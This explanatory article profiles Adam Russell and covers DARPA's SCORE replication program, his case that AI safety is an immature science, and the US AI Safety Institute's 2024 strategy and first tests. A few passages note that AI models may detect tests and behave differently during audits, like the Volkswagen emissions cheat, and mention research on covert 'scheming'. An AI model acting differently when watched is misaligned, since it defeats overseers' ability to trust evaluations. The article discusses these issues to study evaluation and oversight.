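# Adam Russell and measurement science for AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute

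## Russell's background and the DARPA program on research reliability

Adam Russell is an American anthropologist who has spent most of his career designing and running research programs for the US government. In April 2024 he became the first chief vision officer of the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body for testing advanced artificial intelligence. In his work on AI, as earlier in social science, he argues that people who want to act on a field's findings need shared methods, common standards and independently confirmed results, and that government has a role in building these. The largest trial of that idea was SCORE, a military research program he conceived. It began in 2019, and its main results appeared in April 2026.

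### From anthropology to research management

Russell earned a doctorate in social anthropology at Oxford. In 2009 he became a program manager at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Program managers pick a problem, write the call for proposals, set numerical targets and choose which teams to fund, but they rarely run experiments themselves.

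One of his programs there was Tools for Recognizing Useful Signals of Trustworthiness (TRUST), according to *Adam Russell*, his staff biography at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI). NIST's biography, *Adam Russell* (2024), describes this part of his work as "measuring trust and trustworthiness". Trustworthiness can't be measured directly, so a researcher has to choose something observable as a stand-in and then show that it tracks trustworthiness. The same difficulty recurred in Russell's later programs.

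He moved in 2015 to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's funder of high-risk research, where colleagues called him the "DARPAnthropologist". In 2020 he left for the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security. As its chief scientist, he led the creation of INFER, a website that collects forecasts about emerging technologies from many people and combines them into one estimate. The RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, later took over INFER. In May 2022 he became acting deputy director of the new Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) and helped set it up before its first director arrived. He took charge of the Information Sciences Institute's AI division in July 2023, and since early 2026 he has led X-Labs, a National Science Foundation initiative that funds independent research teams.

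### Measurement science and NIST

The AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST's core work is measurement science, or metrology, the study of how to measure things validly, repeatably and with known uncertainty. It maintains national measurement standards, calibrates instruments and sells reference materials that laboratories can use to check their equipment. For example, it sells food laboratories peanut butter whose composition has been carefully measured.

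An AI test score raises the same problems of repeatability and uncertainty as a laboratory reading. Suppose a company reports that its model answered 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly. A second laboratory that repeats the test might get 74, because models often give different answers to the same question and a small change in the instructions can shift the total. If the 100 questions are a random sample of the ones the testers could have asked, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 0.04, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 72 to 88 percent. A rival model that scores 84 has therefore not clearly done better.

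Validity is harder to establish, because rerunning the test doesn't help. If the questions and their answers were in the model's training data, the 80 percent score may reflect memory more than skill in chemistry. The result could still be highly repeatable, and with enough questions the interval could be very narrow.

### What DARPA wanted from SCORE

The Department of Defense wanted to use social and behavioural research to plan operations, guide investments and model how people behave. Much of that research had failed to replicate, and officials had no quick way to tell whether a published finding was reliable. DARPA's *Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE)* (2018), the call for proposals that named Russell as technical contact, described existing ways of judging research as often "slow, inefficient, opaque, and unreliable".

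As a remedy, DARPA proposed software that would give a published claim a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the claim was to hold up. Russell envisioned a kind of credit score for science. One finding might be robust enough to base a policy on, he told The New York Times (2026), while another "might make for a book in the airport". The software would combine many clues from inside a paper, such as its sample size or whether the researchers shared their data, and from outside it, such as the reputation of the author's institution, according to Valdosta State University's *DARPA Officer Talks Social and Behavioral Science Reliability Initiative*, which recounts an interview he gave to Nature Index.

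The program distinguished between reproduction and replication, which people often confuse. Reproduction meant reanalysing a study's original data to see whether the same result came out, while replication meant running the study again, as similarly as possible, with a new sample.

DARPA divided the work into three areas. Data teams would collect claims and test a sample of them by reproduction and replication. Expert teams would score at least 3,000 papers a year, with at least 80 percent accuracy when checked against the data teams' results. Algorithm teams would then develop algorithms to score papers automatically, in under 30 minutes per paper by the end of the program. No organisation could work in more than one area, so none would check its own predictions. DARPA also refused to fund "blackbox" algorithms whose results a defence official could not understand, and it planned to test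 whether people could game the scores.

DARPA graded the algorithms chiefly on how closely they matched the best human experts, and only indirectly on whether claims replicated. The final target was 95 percent confidence in the overlap with those experts. An algorithm could in principle meet that target while copying every mistake the experts made.

### How the teams scored claims and checked them

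The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, managed the program's data. Its *Can machines determine the credibility of research claims?* (2019) described an early plan for a database of about 30,000 claims, about 3,000 of which experts would score. The final sample contained claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields including criminology, economics and psychology.

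Two teams gathered human judgments. The repliCATS project, based at the University of Melbourne, had people discuss a claim in small groups and estimate its chance of replicating, then combined their estimates mathematically. The other team, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets, in which participants traded assets whose payout depended on the result of a replication. If an asset paying one dollar on success trades at 70 cents, the price implies a 70 percent chance of success.

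A market like this needs outcomes to settle the bets, but most claims would never have one. *Replication Markets* (2020) estimated that there would be roughly 100 replications with new data and 150 with existing data, out of 3,000 papers. The team therefore used peer prediction, a family of methods that reward people according to how their answers relate to other participants' answers. This lets organisers pay for careful forecasts without knowing the truth.

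Three more teams built the algorithms. Pennsylvania State University filled prediction markets with trading bots, while the University of Southern California and the company TwoSix Technologies each built a system that assessed claims automatically.

Fewer papers reached replication than any other stage. The researchers deemed 1,500 of the 3,900 papers eligible, started work on 198 and finished 164. The first selection was random, but which replications went ahead depended on feasibility and the interests of available volunteers. Psychology made up 24 percent of the original sample and 35 percent of the completed replications.

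### What the replications found

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports on 274 claims from those 164 papers. The typical replication was large enough to have a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but only 49.3 percent of papers replicated on the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original (95 percent interval, 43.8 to 54.7). About 40 percent showed no significant effect, and nearly 10 percent showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern. Among individual claims, 55.1 percent replicated.

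The median effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A typical finding therefore went from explaining about 6 percent of the variation in an outcome to about 1 percent. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the teams selected only positive results, among which studies with effects inflated by chance are over-represented.

The figure of one half depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. The highest rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, which includes the evidence that had made the claim look true. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original wrong. If a 2009 study of American voters used Barack Obama as its example, researchers replicating it today have to choose between Obama and the current president. Their choice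 depends on a theory of why the example mattered, and that theory may be wrong.

Reproduction should be easier because it needs no new data, but the original data was available for only 24 percent of 600 papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Of the 143 papers the teams could test, 74 percent reproduced at least approximately and 54 percent precisely. The rate of precise reproduction was 77 percent when the original researchers had shared both data and code, but 11 percent when the teams had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. In a separate exercise, at least five analysts per paper reanalysed the data of 100 papers in whatever way each thought best, and about three-quarters of their analyses led to the original conclusion.

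### Grading a set of confidence scores

These outcomes made it possible to grade the forecasts. In this example, two forecasters score six invented claims. A score near 1 means the forecaster expects the claim to replicate.

| Claim | Replicated? | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Bold forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| B | Yes | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
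| C | No | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| D | Yes | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| E | No | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| F | No | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | | | **0.17** | | **0.31** |

The simplest grade is accuracy. If any score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success, both forecasters get four of the six claims right, or 67 percent. A second grade, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a claim that replicated received a higher score than one that failed. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table contains nine pairs of one success and one failure, and both forecasters rank eight of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.89.

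The third grade, the Brier score, separates the two forecasters. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. Someone with no information who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The cautious forecaster scores 0.17. The bold one scores 0.31, worse than the person with no information, because it was nearly certain of the two forecasts it got wrong.

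If scores are well calibrated, about fourteen of twenty claims that each score 0.7 should replicate. An official can use such scores to decide which claims to test first or how much to rely on a whole body of research, but they don't show which claims will fail. A claim can also replicate with an effect too small to justify a policy, or replicate among students and fail among soldiers. Even when a finding replicates, the original study may not have measured what its authors said it measured, which is the same validity problem as in the chemistry test.

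### How well people and machines did

The human forecasters predicted replication fairly well. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, checked both expert methods against 37 replications. Replication Markets had a median accuracy of 73 percent and repliCATS 68 percent, and each had a median AUC of 0.76. The Center for Open Science's announcement gave 76 and 78 percent, which were the figures for the best-performing version of each method. The New York Times reported that experts were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications.

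Judging by the medians, both methods fell short of DARPA's 80 percent target. But with only 37 outcomes, sampling error alone is around 15 percentage points in either direction, which is too large to tell whether either method could meet it.

The machines did worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that all three systems modestly matched the spread of human judgments but "failed to discriminate between replicable and non-replicable claims". The program's design had left this weakness open, because a system could partly match the experts without being able to identify the claims that would replicate. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science and helped lead SCORE, told The New York Times that the systems were picking up some signal but would need to become far more accurate before anyone used them alone.

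Later work has been somewhat more encouraging. In the first round of a public competition to predict replications, no model beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from giving every claim a 50 percent chance. In the second round nearly all did, and median accuracy rose from 51 to 63 percent, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. That was still below what the human groups had achieved on a different set of claims. Combining people and machines may also help. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti and colleagues (2026) found that markets with both human traders and bots matched or beat bot-only markets in all but a few cases.

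Russell had left DARPA by 2020, so others carried out most of this work. The automated credit score he wanted does not yet exist, but the program produced a large public record of which findings held up. Across SCORE, different measures of a paper's credibility were only weakly related to one another, which is some evidence against using shortcuts to judge credibility.

### The replication study that Russell praised

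If half of published findings fail to replicate, better methods might raise the replication rate. Russell pointed to evidence that they do in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI apocalypticism vs. AI optimism* (2024). He said that Nosek's group had adopted strong methods, shared its data and replicated its effects "within up to 96% effect to the original effect", and that this "just never happens" in ordinary research. The transcript misspells Nosek's name and calls the subject "nutrition behavior", but the description fits *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024), which Nosek co-authored.

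Laboratories at four American universities had spent six years on that project. They discovered 16 new effects and then replicated them, using large samples and preregistration (recording hypotheses and an analysis plan before seeing the data). According to the paper, 86 percent of replication attempts gave a significant result in the expected direction. When one laboratory repeated another's finding, the effect was on average 97 percent as large as the original. Russell's number was therefore nearly right if it referred to the size of effects rather than the share of attempts that succeeded.

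The podcast came out on August 2, 2024, but Russell seems to have recorded it months earlier, since he mentions a "recent" British AI summit that was held in November 2023. In September 2024, Nature Human Behaviour retracted the paper after a critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer prompted an investigation of more than seven months. The problem was the paper's explanation for its success. According to the retraction notice, quoted by Jessica (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the authors had misstated the hypotheses their project was designed to test. They had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, though they wrote that they had. They had also chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had reported both data and analyses incompletely.

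Jessica, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the investigation, also found that it used "original discoveries" sometimes for effects from early pilot studies and sometimes for effects from later confirmatory studies. This made it hard to tell what the high replication rate measured. A commenter on her post objected that journals would have to retract huge numbers of papers if they applied this standard to everyone. Jessica agreed that the paper had received unusual scrutiny but thought the retraction was right, partly because reviewers had raised some of the central issues before publication.

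None of the reasons in the retraction notice involves invented data, and the 16 effects may well be real. But the retraction removed the support for Russell's inference that rigorous practices had produced the high replication rate. In his 2018 call for proposals, Russell had warned about exploratory research that looks confirmatory, and had listed preregistration among the signals that might raise a claim's confidence score. An algorithm that used the retracted paper's statement about preregistration without checking it would have scored the paper higher for a safeguard that its main analyses lacked.

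## His case that AI safety was not yet a mature science, 2023 to 2024

SCORE grew out of a worry that officials were acting on social science without knowing which findings to trust. By late 2023 Russell had the same worry about AI safety, and he described it in two interviews. McQuiston (2023) interviewed him for the University of Southern California (USC) in *Beyond ChatGPT*, just after the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The other interview was on Spencer Greenberg's podcast, Clearer Thinking. It came out after Russell joined the US AI Safety Institute, but he is introduced only as a USC director and speaks of the institute as something other people were setting up. Neither interview is a statement of government policy.

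### Engineering speed and scientific speed

At the summit, Russell sat on panels about losing control of AI and about what scientists could do to reduce the risks of the most advanced systems. Afterwards he told McQuiston that companies build and deploy AI "at the speed of engineering", while researchers characterise its risks "at the speed of science", which is much slower. He argued that the science of AI safety has to move faster, because by the time people recognise some of those risks, "it might be too late to some degree".

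The delay matters more when the harm is hard to undo. A bank that finds its lending model unfair can replace it and reconsider the applications it rejected, but a company that has published a model for anyone to download can't get the copies back if the model turns out to help people make a pathogen.

The argument also neglects slowing the engineering down, which would help too. On the podcast, Russell mentioned that option only as a proposal that might come from a follower of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Russell also said there that engineering outstrips the maturing of science "as it always does". If that's true, faster science will shorten the delay without removing it.

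### The hallmarks of a mature science

Russell listed the hallmarks of a mature science in both interviews, and the two lists differ slightly. He didn't say what each hallmark would look like in AI safety, so the examples below are only illustrations.

| Hallmark | Where he named it | What it could mean in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Both | Agreed rules for repeating a test and reporting its uncertainty |
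| Methods | Both | A procedure for finding a model's best performance that any laboratory could follow |
| Confirmatory evidence | Both | Independent teams check a published finding on other models |
| Theory | Both | An account that predicts which training methods produce deceptive models |
| Influence on policy | Both | A law that sets out what happens when a model fails a test |
| Common infrastructure | USC interview | Shared testing software and secure access to models |
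| Community of practice | Podcast | Specialists who learn the same techniques and check each other's work |

He told McQuiston that AI safety had "very little of that". He compared the field to early chemistry, when people were "just throwing things together" to see what happened, and said it had no periodic table yet. Dmitri Mendeleev's table of 1869 arranged the known elements so that similar properties recurred at intervals. He left gaps in the pattern for undiscovered elements and predicted their properties. Chemists discovered one of them, gallium, six years later. An equivalent for AI would let developers work out in advance which designs were dangerous and build safety in from the start.

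Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reached a similar diagnosis in *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), published two months after the USC interview. The paper cited experiments in which subtle changes to the format of a prompt moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had found that relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1) could shift a score by about 5 points. If a safety rule applied above a fixed score, such formatting changes could determine whether a developer's model was subject to it.

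Confirmatory evidence still seems scarce. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The study was a pilot with a single coder, and the true share of papers citing such evidence could be as high as 28 percent. Even that would be low for a field whose results are supposed to guide decisions about dangerous technology.

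### What red teaming leaves out

Russell's most specific complaint on the podcast was about red teaming, which he described as the current approach to safety. That description was too broad, since developers also relied on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with scored answers, but his objection applies to both. Even if a tool does exactly what its makers want, it may change how people behave, and testing the model alone won't detect that. For example, a red team could find nothing wrong with a tutoring chatbot even though its users have it do their homework and learn less.

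Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, cite figures that support his case. By December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI accounted for how people interact with it, and fewer than 10 percent considered the wider context. They also describe how monitoring could inform testing. For example, if monitoring showed that users often misunderstood correct AI-written code, testers could start checking whether the code was readable as well as whether it ran.

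Russell wanted research that joined measurements to their context. He called this "qualintative", a blend of quantitative and qualitative. Greenberg gave an example of why both are necessary. His team had tried to replicate a study claiming that a fair share of the public held psychotic beliefs, and some participants did agree that insects were crawling over their bodies or that the television had messages just for them. When the team asked what they meant, it learned that the first group had lice and the second was talking about targeted advertising. Russell hoped AI could help researchers analyse explanations like these on a large scale without losing their meaning. He admitted that the approach was underdeveloped and had no obvious business model.

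"AI in the Wild" was his name for applying this approach to deployed systems. It was one of three research areas he set out for his division at USC. The others were "AI Now", the use of existing tools in social science, and "AI Next", the development of systems that could reason about causes or learn from groups. AI in the Wild would study what AI does for people and to them. He did not describe a particular study in either interview or say what he would measure first.

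### Apocaloptimism and quorum intelligence

Russell called his outlook "apocaloptimism". When he took up the USC post, he defined it as being "extremely optimistic that there are profound opportunities" while staying aware of the risks (Cohen, 2023, *Adam Russell to Lead USC Information Sciences Institute's Artificial Intelligence Division*). On the podcast, he said he had coined the word in conversation with Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA. He also gave it a stronger meaning there, arguing that both the apocalyptic and the utopian camps could describe "equally plausible futures", so everyone had to get involved.

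Greenberg asked why AI might not simply make people a bit more productive. Russell accepted that people who expected this could be right, but he found it less plausible because the technology can learn and make decisions and because engineers are developing it so quickly. He said he might be more confident that things would work out if a mature safety science already existed. However, the middle outcome isn't unlikely just because the two extremes are vivid, and Russell gave no probabilities for any of the three. He called forecasting the result "a fool's effort", though he acknowledged that he had helped build a forecasting platform.

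"Quorum intelligence" was more tentative still. Russell imagined a test of the network a person can draw on, whereas an IQ test measures only the person. Greenberg pointed out that the score would depend on someone's tools and contacts and on how willing they were to use them. Russell agreed, and also wanted to count what people gave back. For example, ChatGPT might help someone write faster without making anyone else better informed. He couldn't say where a network's boundary would lie, which any such test would have to settle first. He called the idea "wildly under-formed" and expected it to die soon after the podcast.

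### Whether present and future harms need the same remedies

Some people in AI policy worry mainly about present harms such as biased decisions, and others about existential risk, the possibility of AI destroying humanity or permanently ruining its future. Russell told McQuiston that the choice between present and future risks was "a false dichotomy". On the podcast he went further, saying the solutions to both were the same "to some degree". Paraphrasing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he said people should stop trying to make AI safe and start making safe AI. By safe AI he meant more transparent systems that understood cause and effect and could reflect on their own reasoning. He expected such systems to be less biased now and less dangerous later.

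Greenberg asked where the two agendas diverged. Russell mentioned the proposal to shut AI development down, then returned to their shared support for audits, transparency and much more money for safety. He conceded that people might solve the near-term problems and still be surprised by a superintelligent system. But he thought both agendas were basically coordination problems. He said only about a dozen states had to coordinate over nuclear weapons, while AI involves many more parties, who don't agree on whose values it should follow. He thought AI might help by finding points of agreement between opposing groups. He also wondered whether societies could create a taboo against using AI to build biological weapons, though he doubted this was entirely achievable.

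This doesn't really answer Greenberg, because two problems can both require coordination but need different agreements. Making employers audit their hiring software wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model in secret, and job applicants would gain nothing from a limit on the size of new models.

The audits would also differ, because an auditor looking for bias can compare how a system has treated different groups, but one looking for deception has to consider that the model may behave differently during the audit. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) compares this to Volkswagen cars that switched to a cleaner mode during laboratory tests and emitted around 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. AI models have at least part of the ability needed to do the same. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment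 in which models were good at telling transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations.

Some evidence supports Russell. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and concluded that the split between near-term and existential concerns oversimplifies the field. Work on robustness to deliberate attacks, for instance, matters for both. But "robust" was one of their search terms, and they left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk happens, so their method favoured finding overlap. Researchers on the two sides also haven't formed a single field, despite sharing techniques. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), people in the AI safety community often treat research on present harms as marginal, even though many AI safety researchers would probably agree that their field exists to prevent harm from AI.

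### Whether the hallmarks cause reliable knowledge

Russell drew his hallmarks from sciences that had already succeeded, so the list can't show which hallmarks caused their success. One of them, influence on policy, is probably a result of success, and a weak science can have it too.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, describe how research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s gained money, press attention and a community of enthusiastic researchers after a chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs. But the field lacked control conditions and a clear theory of what would count as language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Funding collapsed after he published. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI "scheming"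 (the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend), which they think relies too much on anecdotes.

Standards and methods are more plausibly causes of a science's maturity. Mendeleev couldn't have built his table without the atomic weights that other chemists had measured over decades. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the Wright brothers compiled tables of lift and drag from wind-tunnel experiments well before anyone had a full theory of flight. Scientists built better thermometers because the existing ones disagreed, and according to Weidinger and colleagues, calibrating them led to a deeper understanding of temperature. In all three cases, careful measurement came before the theory and helped produce it. This supports giving a measurement agency like NIST a leading role. The danger is that a field may standardise a test with poor construct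 validity, and every laboratory would then agree on the wrong answer.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) grants that AI gained extraordinary capabilities while lacking many of the foundations of mature disciplines, but safety is harder to establish than capability. As Navaie argues, ordinary AI research has to show that a system can do something, while safety research has to show that it won't do something even under pressure. A single success is enough to prove a capability, but no number of uneventful tests can prove safety, so safety research has to rely much more on the quality of its methods.

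### Whether a science can mature while its object keeps changing

Apollo Research compared evaluation to aviation, which it called nascent in the early twentieth century, maturing from about 1920 to 1950 and mature after about 1960. AI developers release new models every few months, and Weidinger and colleagues note that benchmarks can become obsolete just as fast. Evaluation could not keep up if it took half a century to mature for each kind of model.

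Methods from medicine could help with this problem. Every new drug is different, but drugs can be tested with the same procedure, and monitoring catches some problems that trials miss. For example, a US reporting system helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and officials then adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. AI evaluators could likewise improve their sampling, statistics and incident reporting while the models are still changing.

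Biderman and colleagues propose studying the training process instead of each finished model, since an account of the process could apply to every model it produces. Developers can already use this approach to estimate a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size and computing budget before they train it. Nobody can yet do the same reliably for safety-related behaviour, and some findings change when researchers repeat the training from a different random starting point. Biderman and colleagues add that even good predictions wouldn't be enough, because someone can fit a curve to past results without understanding what causes them.

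Malicious users can also change a model's measured risk without changing the model. Gal imagines a cooking assistant and a two-question test about taking chips out of hot oil and a cake out of the oven. When told that the kitchen has no utensils, the assistant recommends using fingers for the chips but still suggests gloves for the cake, so it fails one of the two questions and gets a risk score of 0.5. When told that there are no gloves either, it fails both and scores 1.0. A red team can report only the greatest harm it has found among the prompts it has tried. The true maximum may be higher, and a better attacker may find it later. With a mature science, testers could measure how hard they had looked, but they couldn't guarantee that they had found the worst case.

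### Critics and defenders of a science of evaluations

Some critics think much of the science already exists. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, points to system safety, a discipline that has studied hazards in software-based systems for decades. Its central lesson is that safety is a property of the whole system, including its users and organisations, and is different from reliability. An accurate face-recognition system can reliably help someone persecute a minority. Aviation can cope with unreliable weather forecasts because pilots train for sudden changes. José Orallo, a Cambridge researcher, told Transformer in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the science of evaluation is "non-existent", mostly because some people ignore the lessons of the past.

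Russell's view was closer to these critics' than his chemistry comparison suggests. He told McQuiston that AI safety needed "systems thinking" and had to draw on anthropology, economics and public policy as well as computer science. Methods from established fields may not transfer easily to AI, however. Weidinger and colleagues, who also want to borrow from those fields, note that developers deliberately leave the uses of generative AI open, which makes it hard to define what to measure. Dobbe's answer is to keep general-purpose AI out of many safety-critical settings.

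An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, makes a more hostile criticism in *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*. The adviser agrees with Russell that the field is immature but draws the opposite conclusion. The adviser argues that if experts can't agree on the basic facts and some of them warn of extinction, companies should have to prove that their research is safe before they continue. In the adviser's view, evaluations let companies continue until somebody else proves a danger. The adviser also says that evaluators depend on the companies for model access, and that evaluations achieve little unless the law requires companies to act on the results.

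Defenders of evaluation reply that it has practical uses in the meantime. Mayne argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that people use test results to direct scarce researchers and grants towards the most serious problems, so bad tests waste both. Commenters on the ControlAI adviser's post pointed out that some regulation already exists, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that legislators can pass stricter rules more easily if competent testers are already at work. One compared AI to medicines. The US government made drug companies prove that their products were safe and effective in 1962, after public outcry over a drug disaster, partly because earlier laws had laid the groundwork.

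## The US AI Safety Institute's strategy and first tests, 2024

Russell joined the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, five months after the Biden administration created it. The institute could test AI models, do research and publish advice, but it had no power to make a company cooperate or to stop a release. It therefore had to persuade companies that better safety science was in their interest.

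### Founding and powers

In 2023 leading AI companies voluntarily agreed with the White House to let the government test their newest models before release. The tests would mainly cover national security dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, and the institute was established in November to support the work the order required of the Department of Commerce, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher and former senior adviser to the institute, recalls in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that its main purpose was to design and run the promised tests.

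Congress never authorised or funded the institute. The Commerce Department paid for it with what Reich calls "couch change" from its existing budget. In the summer of 2024 the institute had only about 20 to 25 staff.

Elizabeth Kelly, who became the institute's director in February 2024, defended its lack of regulatory power in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. She said existing regulators could already deal with particular uses of AI, such as decisions about loans and jobs, while the institute would study the frontier models behind many products. Because those models were changing so quickly, she wanted a research body nimble enough to keep up.

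### Russell's appointment

The U.S. Department of Commerce appointed Russell and four other leaders on April 16, 2024. As chief vision officer, Russell would "shape and help implement the vision and strategy" and explain it to outsiders, according to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had pioneered training AI from human feedback, would run the testing. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, said the new leaders would "help establish the measurement science" behind safe and trustworthy AI.

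Russell was on loan from the University of Southern California (USC), where he still directed the AI division. American law lets universities lend staff to the government while still paying them. Reich, on loan from Stanford, said one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. Russell appears to have left in January 2025, though neither NIST's biography nor USC's gives a date. Reich left on January 17, just before the change of administration.

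ISI says Russell was "responsible for developing USAISI's Strategic Vision", the document that set out the institute's aims. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released it on May 21, five weeks after announcing his appointment, and the institute already had a director and duties under the executive order. Others may well have settled much of the content before he arrived.

### The Strategic Vision

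The document starts from two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the problems the document identifies include a lack of standardised metrics for frontier AI, underdeveloped testing and validation methods, and limited national and global coordination. It sets three goals.

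The first goal is to advance the science of AI safety. The institute planned to test models before release and to research open questions, such as why models produce particular outputs and which safeguards work best. Reich says the staff wanted to replace the "throw spaghetti at the wall practice of red teaming", in which each company made up its own procedure, with tests that others could repeat. They hoped to combine those tests into a framework for managing risk.

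The second goal is to "articulate, demonstrate, and disseminate" safety practices, which mostly meant publishing guidance. In July 2024 the institute released a draft on preventing the deliberate misuse of advanced models, with seven objectives and, by Kelly's count, 21 recommended practices. The public had 45 days to comment. Kelly said the institute would have to revise its guidance quickly and often, whereas governments typically publish guidance and consider the job done.

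The third goal is to support the institutions and communities that work on AI safety. NIST had already formed a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other groups, and in November 2024 the institute helped launch an international network with ten founding members, which did not include China. Reich said such a network could be based on democracy and human rights, which would exclude China, or on open science, which would admit any government willing to share its tests. He saw good arguments for both.

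Kelly admitted that governments rarely put research, testing and guidance in a single body. She thought AI safety needed the combination because it had so many open questions. For example, a surprising test result could suggest a research project, whose findings could improve the next test and the advice to developers.

The Strategic Vision also makes an economic argument: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." It compares AI with aviation, cars and drug development, where, in its account, safety enabled innovation. Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen, similarly said that far fewer people would buy an electric car if it had a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames.

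This argument works best when the customer is the person in danger. If a customer uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients are harmed, but the customer may be satisfied with the model. Fear of losing customers therefore gives a developer less reason to prevent this kind of harm, which the institute mainly tested for. Aircraft makers, carmakers and drug companies are also awkward precedents for a voluntary body because they have to meet safety rules by law. But regulators in those industries rely on agreed tests, and AI had few of them in 2024.

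### How much of the strategy was Russell's

The principle that AI safety depends on science closely matches what Russell had said in 2023, and the document repeats his phrase "mature science". The missing metrics and test methods correspond to two of his hallmarks of such a science. He had also described AI safety as largely a coordination problem. However, many others held these views, including Reich, who calls AI an "immature discipline". The economic argument sounds more like Raimondo, who, according to Kelly, had often said that Commerce's goal was to spur safe innovation.

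The three goals omit one of Russell's main interests, research on deployed systems, which he called "AI in the Wild". An undated event notice, Luma's *Tethics & Chill*, credits him with a vision called "H > AI", meaning that humans should be greater than AI, greater because of it and greater with it. The organisers wrote that this vision guided his work on the strategy, but they did not identify any part of the document that it had influenced.

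Very few of Russell's own remarks in office are public. In *US AI Safety Institute aims to stay nimble, build trust, official says*, the regulatory news service MLex reported him as saying that the institute was growing quickly to take on the "impossible mission" of fostering safe AI development with partners abroad. Kelly also emphasized staying nimble and building trust, so it is hard to tell much from the report about what Russell personally added.

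### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In November 2024 the institute and its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), published tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was the first time the two had shared results from parallel tests of a model before its release, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). The tests covered biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards against misuse. The institutes compared the model with its previous version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. Much more capable models have since replaced all four, so the scores are only of historical interest.

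In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, meaning it could take actions as well as answer questions. The testers' software sent it a description of the task and the available tools. The model reasoned about what to do and proposed a command, which the software ran on an isolated virtual computer. The software then added the result to the next prompt, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of time.

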